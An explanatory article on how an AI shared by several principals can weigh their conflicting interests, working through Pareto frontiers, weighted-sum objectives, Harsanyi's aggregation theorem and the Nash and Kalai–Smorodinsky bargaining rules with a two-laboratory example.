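# Weighted-sum objectives and shifting priority weights for AI serving several principals

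## What does it mean for one AI to serve several principals?

An AI system serves several principals when it acts on behalf of more than one person, organisation or state at once. The principals rarely want exactly the same things, so somebody has to decide, openly or by default, how much each one's interests count when they conflict. Economists have long studied this question in governments, contracts and bargaining, and most of the theory for AI builds on their work.

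A small example illustrates nearly all of the problem. Alice and Bob each run a small laboratory. Neither can afford an AI research system alone, so they buy one together. The system can work only a fixed number of hours each year, and any hour it spends on Alice's projects is unavailable for Bob's. Neither of them can change its instructions once it is running, so they must agree beforehand on how it will behave.

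### The terms of the problem

Alice and Bob are the system's *principals*, meaning the people, organisations or states on whose behalf it acts. The word comes from economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the term to AI and treats the list of principals as open to dispute. It might include the users, the designers, the company that owns the system, or people who have no say in the system but live with its effects. According to LaCroix, a system can perform well and hide nothing, yet still serve one group at the expense of another. If Alice and Bob both study the medical records of a woman called Carol, she is not a principal, and no choice of weights between Alice and Bob will protect her.

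An *outcome* is a full description of everything that matters to either principal, here which projects got the hours and what came of them. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the AI does, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of observations. A policy can be fixed ("give Alice the first three months"), depend on results ("work on Alice's protein project until it has failed twice, then give Bob the remaining hours"), or be random ("toss a coin on the first of January and give the winner the whole year"). *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) formulated the problem this way for AI. It defines a policy as a series of rules, one for each time step, that use everything the system has observed and done so far to assign a probability to each available action.

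*Utility* is a number that scores how good an outcome is for one principal. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of the utilities of all the outcomes it might lead to, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. In symbols, if U_j is the utility function of principal j, and P_j(s; π) is the probability that j gives to outcome s under policy π, then

E_j(π) = Σ P_j(s; π) · U_j(s), summed over all outcomes s.

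The subscript on the probability shows whose beliefs it represents. Alice and Bob each judge a policy by their own probabilities, which makes no difference as long as they agree about the facts.

Alice has one urgent project and several marginal ones, so her first hours are worth far more to her than her last. If her share of the year is s, her utility is the square root of s. Bob's projects are all about equally good, so his utility is his share, 1 − s. For each of them, a full year has a utility of 1 and no time has a utility of 0.

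### The frontier

If Alice receives a share s, her utility is x = √s and Bob's is y = 1 − s = 1 − x². No policy, even a randomised one, can give Bob more than 1 − x² when Alice's utility is x. Both utilities lie between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Alice's utility, x | Bob's utility, y |
|---|---|---|
| All hours to Bob | 0 | 1 |
| A quarter of the hours to Alice | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 36% of the hours to Alice | 0.6 | 0.64 |
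| 64% of the hours to Alice | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| All hours to Alice | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss for the whole year | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin toss in the last row is wasteful. It gives Alice an expected utility of 0.5, but a guaranteed quarter of the hours would give her the same utility and raise Bob's from 0.5 to 0.75. They could also share the gain by giving Alice 36% of the hours, which yields utilities of 0.6 for her and 0.64 for Bob. Both prefer this to the toss.

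The *feasible set* contains every pair (x, y) that some policy achieves. Here it is the curve y = 1 − x² and everything beneath it down to the axes. Policies can reach the points beneath the curve by leaving the machine idle for part of the year. The set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Critch and Russell get this property by letting the AI choose at random, before it starts, which of two policies to follow from then on. A half-and-half mixture of two policies gives each principal an expected utility midway between what the two policies give.

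A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. The pairs of utilities that such policies give form the *Pareto frontier*, which in this case is the curve itself. Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement. Even the point (1, 0), where the machine ignores Bob, lies on the frontier, since any hour given to Bob would leave Alice worse off. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier single-author version of the same work, Critch (2017) points out that a policy of serving one nation and disregarding another is Pareto-optimal, though no one would expect the second nation to agree to it.

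The deals Bob would accept depend on what he would get without one. The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities that the principals get if they fail to agree on a shared AI. Alice and Bob cannot afford a machine separately, so theirs is (0, 0). If Alice could rent a weaker machine worth 0.5 to her, and Bob could rent one worth 0.2 to him, the disagreement point would be (0.5, 0.2). Alice would then refuse anything to the left of (0.5, 0.75) on the curve, and Bob would refuse anything to the right of roughly (0.89, 0.2). Both would still gain along the long stretch of frontier between those points, but any move along it would make one of them better off and the other worse off.

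A *priority weight* is the number by which the AI's objective multiplies a principal's expected utility. With weights w_A and w_B, the AI picks the policy that maximises w_A·x + w_B·y. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some such sum, for reasons given below, so a disagreement over which point on the frontier to choose is also a disagreement over weights.

### Why "equal weights" means nothing yet

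Equal weights look like the obvious place to start. The trouble is that the numbers they multiply have no natural size.

A utility function represents preferences over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same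 preferences. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) states the general rule that if u is a person's utility function, then so is au + b, for any positive a and any b.

Alice's square root has this sort of meaning. She is indifferent between a guaranteed quarter of the hours and a coin toss for all of them, while Bob is indifferent between a guaranteed quarter and a one-in-four chance of the whole year. These preferences don't show whether a full year matters more to Alice than to Bob. Two people may make the same choices among the three cities, including lotteries over them, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Comparing how much an outcome matters to each person requires a further assumption from outside their utility functions.

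Rescaling a utility can greatly change the allocation that equal weights produce. On the scales used so far, equal weights mean maximising x + 1 − x², which peaks at x = 0.5 and gives Alice a quarter of the hours. Recording Alice's utility on a scale from 0 to 2 changes neither her preferences nor the machine, but equal weights then mean maximising 2x + 1 − x², which peaks at x = 1 and gives Alice all the hours.

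Unlike changing the unit, moving the zero point of Alice's utility scale cannot change which policy has the highest weighted sum. If she adds 10 to all her scores, every policy's total rises by the same amount. The zero does matter for rules that multiply utilities together or compare their levels, and for bargaining, Nash fixed it by assigning zero utility to the absence of cooperation. This still leaves the unit arbitrary, and a priority weight rescales the unit, so doubling Alice's weight has the same effect as doubling all her scores.

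One convention, used in the table, is to score each principal's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1. This is workable but not neutral. Suppose someone adds to the list of outcomes a prize that is twice as good for Alice as the whole year, but that the machine cannot deliver. Her full year now scores only 0.5. In terms of the old x, equal weights now mean maximising 0.5x + 1 − x², which peaks at x = 0.25. Alice's share of the hours drops from a quarter to a sixteenth because of an outcome that will never happen. A statement that an AI "weights its users equally" is therefore incomplete unless it also explains how the scales were set.

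Before a principal's utility function can be weighted, the principal must have one, which requires ranking every pair of options consistently. The theory mostly assumes that principals can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Consistent ranking is surely harder for a state with rival ministries.

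### Different wants and different beliefs

So far Alice and Bob have disagreed because they want different things, but they could also want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Suppose both laboratories are looking for a treatment for the same disease, and neither cares who finds it. Alice thinks the first of two compounds will probably work, and Bob thinks the second will. They would score every outcome identically but still disagree about how to use the machine's time. In the formula for expected utility, the first kind of disagreement is a difference in U_j and the second is a difference in P_j.

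Critch and Russell allow principals to differ in both beliefs and values. In their model, each principal has a complete description of the situation: the possible states of the world, how the AI's actions change them, what the AI is likely to observe, and how good each course of events would be. Two principals need to agree only on the possible actions, the possible observations and the number of time steps. The model does assume that they know one another's beliefs at the start and still disagree, which is a demanding condition. If Bob is confident because he has seen trial data that Alice has not, Alice ought to treat his confidence as evidence, and Critch concedes that the assumption is unrealistic in such a case.

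The two kinds of conflict need separate treatment because evidence can settle only one of them. A trial of the compounds could show that Alice was wrong, but no experiment would show that Bob's projects deserve the hours more than hers. The first half of the discussion below assumes that the principals share their beliefs, and the second half does not. Both halves assume that the AI carries out the policy its principals chose. It might fail to do so because its objective is badly specified or because its principals cannot check its behaviour. LaCroix counts these as separate sources of misalignment, and Critch says that aligning a machine with even one person is already a hard problem.

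### Why share an AI at all?

Alice and Bob share a machine because of its price. Critch and Russell also consider office software that a team controls jointly instead of each member having a personal assistant, a set of household robots that answers to a whole family, and a security system that several companies or nations run together. In each case, the alternative is a separate system for each principal, and those systems may interfere with one another. Critch imagines, for example, a couple whose two robots continue the couple's disputes.

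A larger case prompted the work. Two nations, friendly or hostile, must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI jointly. If they cannot agree on its policy, each may build its own, and the resulting race leaves both less time to make their systems safe. Critch and Russell hold that everyone loses in such a race. They hope that a better understanding of shared control will make joint ownership attractive enough to compete with racing. Critch adds that the bargaining must also be simple, since parties tend to abandon negotiations they find too difficult.

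The strength of this argument depends largely on what the parties believe. MIRI's *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a result by Critch, who was a research fellow there, argues for cooperation on the grounds that, if alignment is very hard, the difference between a superintelligent AI with one group's values and one with another group's values is small compared with the difference between either and a misaligned one. A developer who accepts that premise has strong reason to cooperate. But the announcement also notes that developers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and one who expects to win the race with a safe system has a fairly good disagreement point, the outcome if no agreement is reached. Racing also differs from the simple bargaining situation Nash studied, in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent, because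 a nation that builds alone changes the value of the other nation's disagreement point.

Simpler shared AI systems already exist in workplaces. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the objective of such a system as a sum of the users' utilities, each multiplied by a priority weight that someone outside the system supplies. The objective is subject to hard rules about whose orders take precedence and who may see what. They tested 26 language models in simulated offices. In one task, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue, and the AI must decide which requests to accept and carry those out. Conflict between users lowered accuracy for nearly every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

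The way developers build these models may be part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues point out that training data usually has a single user giving instructions. The interfaces they tested also had no separate places for several users, so everyone's requests had to go into one user's message with names attached. The offices and their staff were synthetic, and the experimenters fixed the order of authority in advance. The test could therefore show whether a model misapplied the priorities it was given, but not whether those priorities were good.

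## Why do Pareto-optimal policies maximise a weighted sum of utilities?

Yang and colleagues wrote a weighted sum into the objective of their office systems. Alice and Bob have not agreed to a weighted sum, but suppose they agree that their policy should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither could gain without the other losing. For geometric reasons, any such policy also maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, even if neither of them has ever thought about weights.

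### The touching line

At the point (0.5, 0.75), Alice has a quarter of the hours. The line x + y = 1.25 passes through it. Everywhere on the frontier y = 1 − x², so

x + y = x + 1 − x² = 1.25 − (x − 0.5)²,

which is never more than 1.25. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line and touches it only at (0.5, 0.75). With equal weights, x + y is the AI's objective, which is why they gave Alice a quarter of the hours in the previous section.

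Such a line exists at every Pareto-optimal point if the feasible set is convex. The proof has five steps.

1. The feasible set F is convex, because the AI can choose between any two policies by lottery before it starts.
2. Take a Pareto-optimal pair of utilities (a, b). Let Q be the set of all pairs that are better for both principals, with x > a and y > b. Q is also convex, and it contains no feasible point, since such a point would make both principals better off than (a, b).
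3. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are numbers w_A and w_B, not both zero, and a number c, such that w_A·x + w_B·y is at most c everywhere in F and at least c everywhere in Q.
4. Neither w_A nor w_B is negative. Q stretches without limit to the right and upwards, so if w_A were negative, moving far enough to the right would bring the sum below c.
5. The pair (a, b) belongs to F, so its sum is at most c. It is also the corner of Q, with points of Q as close to it as one likes, so its sum is at least c. Its sum is therefore exactly c, and no feasible policy has a higher one.

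With three principals the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions. The argument doesn't change.

The slope of the line is −w_A/w_B, so the ratio of the weights is the amount of Bob's utility that the AI will give up for one more unit of Alice's. In the running example, the slope of the frontier at any point is −2x, so the ratio is 2x to 1.

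| Alice's weight : Bob's weight | Alice's utility, x | Bob's utility, y | Alice's share of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1.2 : 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 1.6 : 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2 : 1 or higher | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The proof starts with a Pareto-optimal point and derives weights for which that point maximises the weighted sum. Someone has to choose the point first, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer one row of the table over another.

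### What happens when a weight is zero

The converse also holds if both weights are positive. A policy that was better for one person and no worse for the other would have a higher sum, so a policy with the highest sum must be Pareto-optimal. This argument fails if one weight is zero. Suppose Alice runs out of data after 64% of the hours, so her utility cannot exceed 0.8. With a weight of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, the points (0.8, 0.36) and (0.8, 0) have the same score, although the second leaves the machine idle for the other 36% of the hours, which Bob could have used.

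Requiring every weight to be positive rules out the wasteful policies, but it also rules out some Pareto-optimal ones. Giving Bob all the hours is Pareto-optimal, yet no positive weight for Alice selects it. Even if her weight is a thousandth of Bob's, the sum peaks at x = 0.0005, which still gives her a small part of the year. Strictly positive weights therefore always give a Pareto-optimal policy, but a Pareto-optimal policy is only guaranteed to maximise the sum for some weights that are non-negative and not all zero.

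*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where both difficulties arise at a single point. Two people divide one unit of each of two goods. The first person's utility is the amount they get of the first good. The second person's is the square root of their amount of the first good, plus their amount of the second. If the first person gets all of the first good and the second person gets all of the second, each has a utility of 1 and nothing is wasted. This allocation doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any positive weights, because the square root rises so steeply near zero that giving the second person a tiny amount of the first good always increases the sum. It does maximise the sum if the second person's weight is zero, but so does giving the first person all of the first good and throwing the second good away.

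Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. In this example, the first round maximises only the first person's utility, which leaves a tie among all the allocations that give this person a utility of 1. The second round gives both people positive weights but is limited to the tied allocations, so the second good goes to the person who wants it. Che and colleagues prove that a point in a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if it remains after some sequence of such rounds, with non-negative weights throughout and positive weights for everyone in the last round. The number of rounds never needs to exceed the number of people.

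A revised version of the paper, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, does the same in one step with infinitesimal weights, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An AI that gave Bob an infinitesimal weight would help him only when doing so did not make Alice worse off. Shrinking an ordinary weight towards zero does not always work instead, because with three or more principals the limit can be a point that is not Pareto-optimal.

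The AI papers do not address this gap. Critch and Russell state that a policy is Pareto-optimal "if and only if" it maximises a sum with non-negative weights. On their definition of Pareto-optimality, which is the usual one, the "if" half is false when a weight is zero. Critch had made the same statement earlier, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) repeats it. In those two papers the statement is correct, but only because their formal definition is weaker and excludes a policy only if some alternative is better for both principals. The idle machine at (0.8, 0) would meet this definition, since no policy gives Alice more than 0.8. The abstract of the 2018 paper nevertheless uses the stricter definition, under which a policy cannot be improved for one principal without a sacrifice by another.

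The error matters little, because the feasible set in these models is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Che and colleagues show that strictly positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal point of such a set. Alice and Bob's feasible set becomes a polytope if the machine's year is divided into 8,760 hours, each of which must go whole to one of them or be assigned by lottery. Giving Alice the first hour would then add about 0.0107 to her utility and take about 0.0001 from Bob's. If her weight is below about 1% of his, the weighted sum is highest when Bob gets every hour. Replacing "non-negative" with "positive" would make Critch and Russell's statement true.

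### Harsanyi's theorem

Critch and Russell credit the weighted sum to the economist John Harsanyi, as do Desai and colleagues. Harsanyi proved a different result, which is stronger in one respect.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, began from a retreat in economics. The old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable satisfactions had not survived criticism, and Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with a "social welfare function" of whatever form a person's ethical judgments recommended. Harsanyi recovered the sum from axioms. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets them out for a fixed population choosing among lotteries:

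- Each individual's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, made on behalf of the group, obeys them too.
- If every individual ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the group, and if one of them also ranks it strictly higher, the group ranks it strictly higher.

The group therefore ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, with weights that depend on the scale of each utility function. Choosing those scales suitably makes it an unweighted sum.

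When every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the third axiom makes the group indifferent too, so the group's score can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Expected utility theory also requires the group's score for a mixture of two lotteries to be the average of its scores for the two, weighted by their probabilities. The group's score is therefore linear in the individuals' expected utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The strict part of the third axiom makes the weights positive.

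The geometric theorem guarantees weights only for one policy and one feasible set, so the weights can change when circumstances do. Suppose Alice and Bob tell the AI to keep their expected utilities equal and as high as possible. On the frontier in the running example, this gives each of them about 0.62, which is Pareto-optimal and maximises a sum with weights of about 1.24 for Alice to 1 for Bob. Now suppose an upgrade doubles what any share of the year is worth to Bob, so that the frontier becomes y = 2(1 − x²). The same instruction now gives each of them about 0.78, which is also Pareto-optimal but maximises a sum with weights of about 3.12 to 1. Harsanyi's theorem gives a single set of weights for all choices, but only for a group that already ranks every lottery in the way the axioms require.

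Alice and Bob's instruction violates the second axiom. It ranks giving Alice the machine for the whole year equally with giving it to Bob, but ranks a coin toss between the two above either. Under expected utility theory, a lottery over two equally good outcomes is as good as each of them. Greaves notes that Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen, among others, questioned whether these axioms should govern a ranking made for a whole group. If the machine had to go to one laboratory for the year, many people would prefer a coin toss to simply giving it to Alice because they think the toss is fairer, but the axiom rules out that preference.

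Neither theorem determines the weights. Both allow any ratio between them, such as 1 to 1 or a million to 1. If the principals have the same beliefs, weights set at the start can stay fixed while the AI learns, but this no longer holds when their beliefs differ, as a later section explains.

### Does the sum measure anything?

Harsanyi saw the theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen replied that it yields "only linearity". *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) traces the objection to how expected utility theory constructs utilities. They represent a person's choices among lotteries, but may not measure how well that person's life goes.

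Alice's square root could, for instance, reflect only her dislike of risk. A quarter of the hours might do her exactly a quarter as much good as the whole year, even though she values it the same as an even chance of the whole year. If Bob's well-being is also proportional to his hours, total well-being is the same for every split that uses all of them. Equal weights on their utilities would still give Alice a quarter, so the sum the AI maximises would not be a sum of well-being.

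John Weymark, an economist who developed Sen's criticism, added that even the linearity is a matter of convention. Ranking policies by the square of Alice's expected utility would describe her preferences just as accurately. Written in terms of that score, the group's objective contains a square root and is no longer a weighted sum. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) objects that the theory of choice under risk provides only rankings, not the amounts that utilitarianism requires.

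Harsanyi responded by adopting the scale derived from lotteries as the measure of well-being. To critics, this scale seems to measure something else. Greaves defends his choice by arguing that the early utilitarians had never settled on a way to measure how much better one outcome is for a person than another. If "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, there was no correct scale for Harsanyi to depart from, and the dispute is mostly about terminology.

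Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a formal defence. They imagine an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's axioms. Under some technical conditions, the well-being scores must then match the lottery-based utilities, apart from the choice of unit and zero.

The example of cautious Alice shows how the assumption works. An observer who thinks her well-being is proportional to her hours must rank all full-use splits equally. By expected utility theory, the observer must then rank a coin toss for the whole year equally with guaranteeing Alice a quarter of it. But Alice is indifferent between these two policies and Bob prefers the guarantee, so by the third axiom the guarantee must be better. The observer must give up either the axioms or that view of Alice's well-being.

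The defence is therefore only as strong as the case for applying the axioms to total well-being under risk, which is much of what Sen doubted. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that their result supports a weighted sum but doesn't show that each person should count equally. The dispute matters less for two laboratories sharing a machine than it does for ethics, because the laboratories can treat the weights as terms of an agreement. It would matter a lot if the machine's owner publicly claimed that the result was the greatest good of its users.

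### Where weights do not settle the choice

As the previous section showed, doubling the scale of Alice's utility moves the equal-weight choice from (0.5, 0.75) to her maximum. The doubling stretches the frontier sideways. With X as Alice's utility on the new scale, the frontier is y = 1 − X²/4 and its slope is −X/2. The equal-weight line has slope −1, so it touches the frontier at X = 2, where Alice has the whole year.

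The proof also relied on lotteries. Suppose there are only three policies, which give Alice and Bob utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the policies' weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no weights select the third policy. This is no loss if lotteries are allowed, because a coin flip between the first two policies gives expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), which both principals prefer to the third.

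However, two governments choosing a site for a joint data centre might refuse to decide by coin toss. The compromise site is then Pareto-optimal among the remaining policies, but maximising a weighted sum still never selects it. Maximising the lower of the two utilities would. If the decision recurs every year and utilities add up over time, taking turns can replace the coin toss. If the decision is made only once, an AI that maximises a weighted sum will always choose one government's preferred site over the compromise.

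Finally, the touching line may meet the frontier along a whole stretch instead of at a point. If Alice's projects were all equally good, like Bob's, the frontier would be the straight line y = 1 − x. With equal weights, every split of the year would have the same weighted sum, so all of them would be optimal. With unequal weights, even 51 for Alice and 49 for Bob, the person with the larger weight would get the entire year, so no weights make an even split the only optimum.

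Critch and Russell give a milder example, in which Alice and Bob divide a cake and each values none of it at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30. When the weights add up to 1 and Alice's is between one third and two thirds, the AI cuts the cake in half. When hers is exactly one third, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and so does any lottery between the two. More generally, when the set of achievable utilities is a polytope, every Pareto-optimal point maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, but all the points along an edge tie for some weights. Principals who want a point partway along such an edge have to specify the split or lottery in their contract as well as the weights, because the weights alone don't guarantee it.

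## What weights follow from a bargain between the principals?

Alice and Bob could negotiate about hours and agree that Alice gets a third of the year, or negotiate about the AI's objective and agree on a weight of 1.155 for her and 1 for him. On their frontier, both agreements give the same division of hours. A third of the hours gives Alice a utility of 0.577. The slope of the frontier there is −2 × 0.577, or about −1.155, and its magnitude is the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's. Critch considers the second kind of negotiation, in which the parties choose the weights directly.

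As the previous section showed, weights alone may not settle the outcome when part of the frontier is straight, so it is usually safer to agree on an outcome first and then work out the weights. Bargaining theory also starts with the outcome. A bargaining rule picks one point on the frontier, given the feasible set and the disagreement point.

### Nash's product rule

Nash asked what two rational people should expect from a deal if they bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He derived his answer from four conditions.

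- Efficiency: no feasible alternative is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of one person's utility does not change the chosen outcome.
- Independence: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the outcome that maximizes (x − d_A)(y − d_B), the product of the gains over the disagreement point (d_A, d_B).

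To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have x + y above 2. If one did, the segment from it to (1, 1) would also be feasible, by convexity, and points on it near (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line x + y = 2. By efficiency and symmetry, (1, 1) is the solution of the larger set, and by independence it is also the solution of the smaller one.

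The same argument yields the weights. In the rescaled units, (1, 1) maximises the plain sum x + y, so the weights are equal. Rescaling divided each person's gain by its size at the solution, so in the original units

w_i is proportional to 1 / (u_i − d_i),

where u_i is the utility that principal i gets from the deal.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product of Alice's and Bob's gains is x(1 − x²). It peaks where 1 − 3x² = 0, at (0.577, 0.667). The formula gives weights of 1/0.577 and 1/0.667, a ratio of 1.155, which matches the slope at that point. Alice gets only a third of the hours but has the larger weight, because the formula gives more weight to whoever gains less on the scales in use.

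If Alice doubles all her scores, her gain doubles and her weight halves, so her share of the hours stays at a third, unlike under equal weights.

Nash's own example shows how the weights apply to individual items. Bill and Jack barter nine small goods without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the implied weights are 5 for Bill and 12 for Jack. The same trade results if each good goes to the person with the higher weighted value, meaning his value for the good multiplied by his weight. The ball, for instance, is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. The weighted values are 10 and 12, so Jack gets the ball, whereas Bill would have kept it under equal weights.

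### Unequal bargaining power

The symmetry condition assumes equal bargaining skill. Without it, each principal i can have a different bargaining power θ_i, and the rule maximises the product of the gains u_i − d_i, each raised to the power θ_i. Brangewitz and Gamp (2011), in *Inner Core, Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions and Competitive Payoffs*, derive the weights by taking logarithms, which turns the product into the sum of θ_i · log(u_i − d_i). This sum rises at the rate θ_i / (u_i − d_i) as principal i's utility increases. At the best point, no small move within the feasible set can increase the sum, so that point also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with the rates at that point as weights.

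If Alice has twice Bob's bargaining power, the AI maximises x²(1 − x²). She gets half the year, and the weight ratio rises to 1.414. Solutions of this kind also belong to the inner core, a stability condition that a later section discusses. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) uses the same ratio to weight tasks in training.

The calculation also works in reverse. Multiplying each principal's weight by their gain gives the bargaining powers that would explain the deal. Equal weights give Alice and Bob (0.5, 0.75), which corresponds to powers of 40% for Alice and 60% for Bob. Any deal in which both gain fits some pair of powers, so "unequal bargaining power" explains little without independent evidence of it.

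Patience is one possible source of power. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a model in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection shrinks the pie's value. If a rejection halves the value, the first proposer gets two thirds. If a rejection reduces it by only 1%, the first proposer gets 50.25%, close to the even split under Nash's symmetric rule.

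### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Critics have long disputed the independence condition because it lets someone end up worse off when the options improve. Suppose Alice and Bob's machine could offer them utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (2/3, 2/3), or any lottery over these. Nash's rule picks (2/3, 2/3). An upgrade then adds a policy worth (1/2, 1). The product of its utilities is 0.5, compared with 0.44 for the old choice, so Nash's rule switches to it. Alice's utility falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though all the earlier options are still available.

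Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace independence with monotonicity, which rules this out. Suppose a change leaves the disagreement point and Bob's best attainable utility unchanged, and Alice's highest possible utility does not fall for any utility Bob might receive. Monotonicity requires that the change not make Alice worse off. The same holds with Alice and Bob swapped.

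Together with Nash's other three conditions, this determines a different rule:

1. Find the highest utility each principal could reach while leaving the other no worse off than at the disagreement point.
2. Plot these two numbers as a single "ideal point", which is usually out of reach.
3. Draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, and choose the point where it crosses the frontier.

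Each principal then receives the same fraction of the largest gain available to them. In the example, the rule gives (2/3, 2/3) before and after the upgrade. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, proves that the two rules never differ by more than they do in this example. When both principals' utilities run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at best, the two solutions are at most 0.372 apart.

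There is no general formula for the weights here, so they have to come from the slope of the frontier at the bargained point. Alice and Bob each get 0 without a deal and can get at most 1 with one, so the bargain falls where the line x = y meets their frontier, at (0.618, 0.618). The slope there gives a weight ratio of 1.236, and Alice gets 38% of the hours.

Because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives up independence, removing options it would not have chosen can change its result. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that Alice runs out of data after 64% of the hours. Her best attainable utility falls to 0.8, and the crossing point moves to (0.554, 0.693). Her share drops from 38% to 31%, even though neither rule would have given her as much as 64% without the limit. Nash's rule still gives her a third. Bob therefore has a motive under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to press for a cap on Alice's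 hours that looks harmless.

Garrido-Merchán mistakenly lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as dependent on the scale of the utilities. Doubling Alice's scores doubles both her gain and her largest possible gain, so the ratio between them stays the same. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, correctly counts both rules as scale invariant. The egalitarian rule, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines as giving everyone an equal gain over the disagreement point, does depend on scale. On the original scales it also picks (0.618, 0.618), but if Alice doubles her scores, the rule cuts her share of the hours from 38% to 17%.

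The weights can also be set first. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives a rule that divides each utility by its best attainable value and then maximises the sum, which for Alice and Bob gives the equal-weights point (0.5, 0.75). Steinerberger shows how fragile this rule can be by adding the point (1, 0.01) to a feasible set that is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rule then picks the added point because its sum, 1.01, is the largest available, so the first person gets 1 and the second gets 0.01. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both stay close to an even split.

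### What a better fallback is worth

Suppose Alice could rent a small machine alone, and that it is worth 0.4 to her, the same as 16% of the shared machine's hours. Nash's rule now maximises (x − 0.4)(1 − x²). For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the line now runs from (0.4, 0) to (1, 0.84), because Bob can get at most 0.84 while Alice keeps 0.4.

| Alice's fallback | Rule | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Alice's share of the hours | Alice's weight relative to Bob's |
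|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 33% | 1.155 |
| 0 | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 38% | 1.236 |
| 0 | Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.618 | 38% | 1.236 |
| 0.4 | Nash | 0.726 | 0.473 | 53% | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.732 | 0.465 | 54% | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | Egalitarian | 0.785 | 0.385 | 62% | 1.57 |

In this example, the fallback affects Alice's share much more than the choice between the two main rules does. Switching from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky adds at most about 5 percentage points to her share, while the option to rent a machine adds 19 points under Nash's rule, even though she never uses it.

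An obvious objection is that a laboratory or state that is already rich has better alternatives to a bargain, so the AI will give its interests more weight for that reason alone. John Rawls made a similar complaint about basing justice on bargaining. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) quotes him as saying that the approach lacks a status quo "acceptable from a moral point of view".

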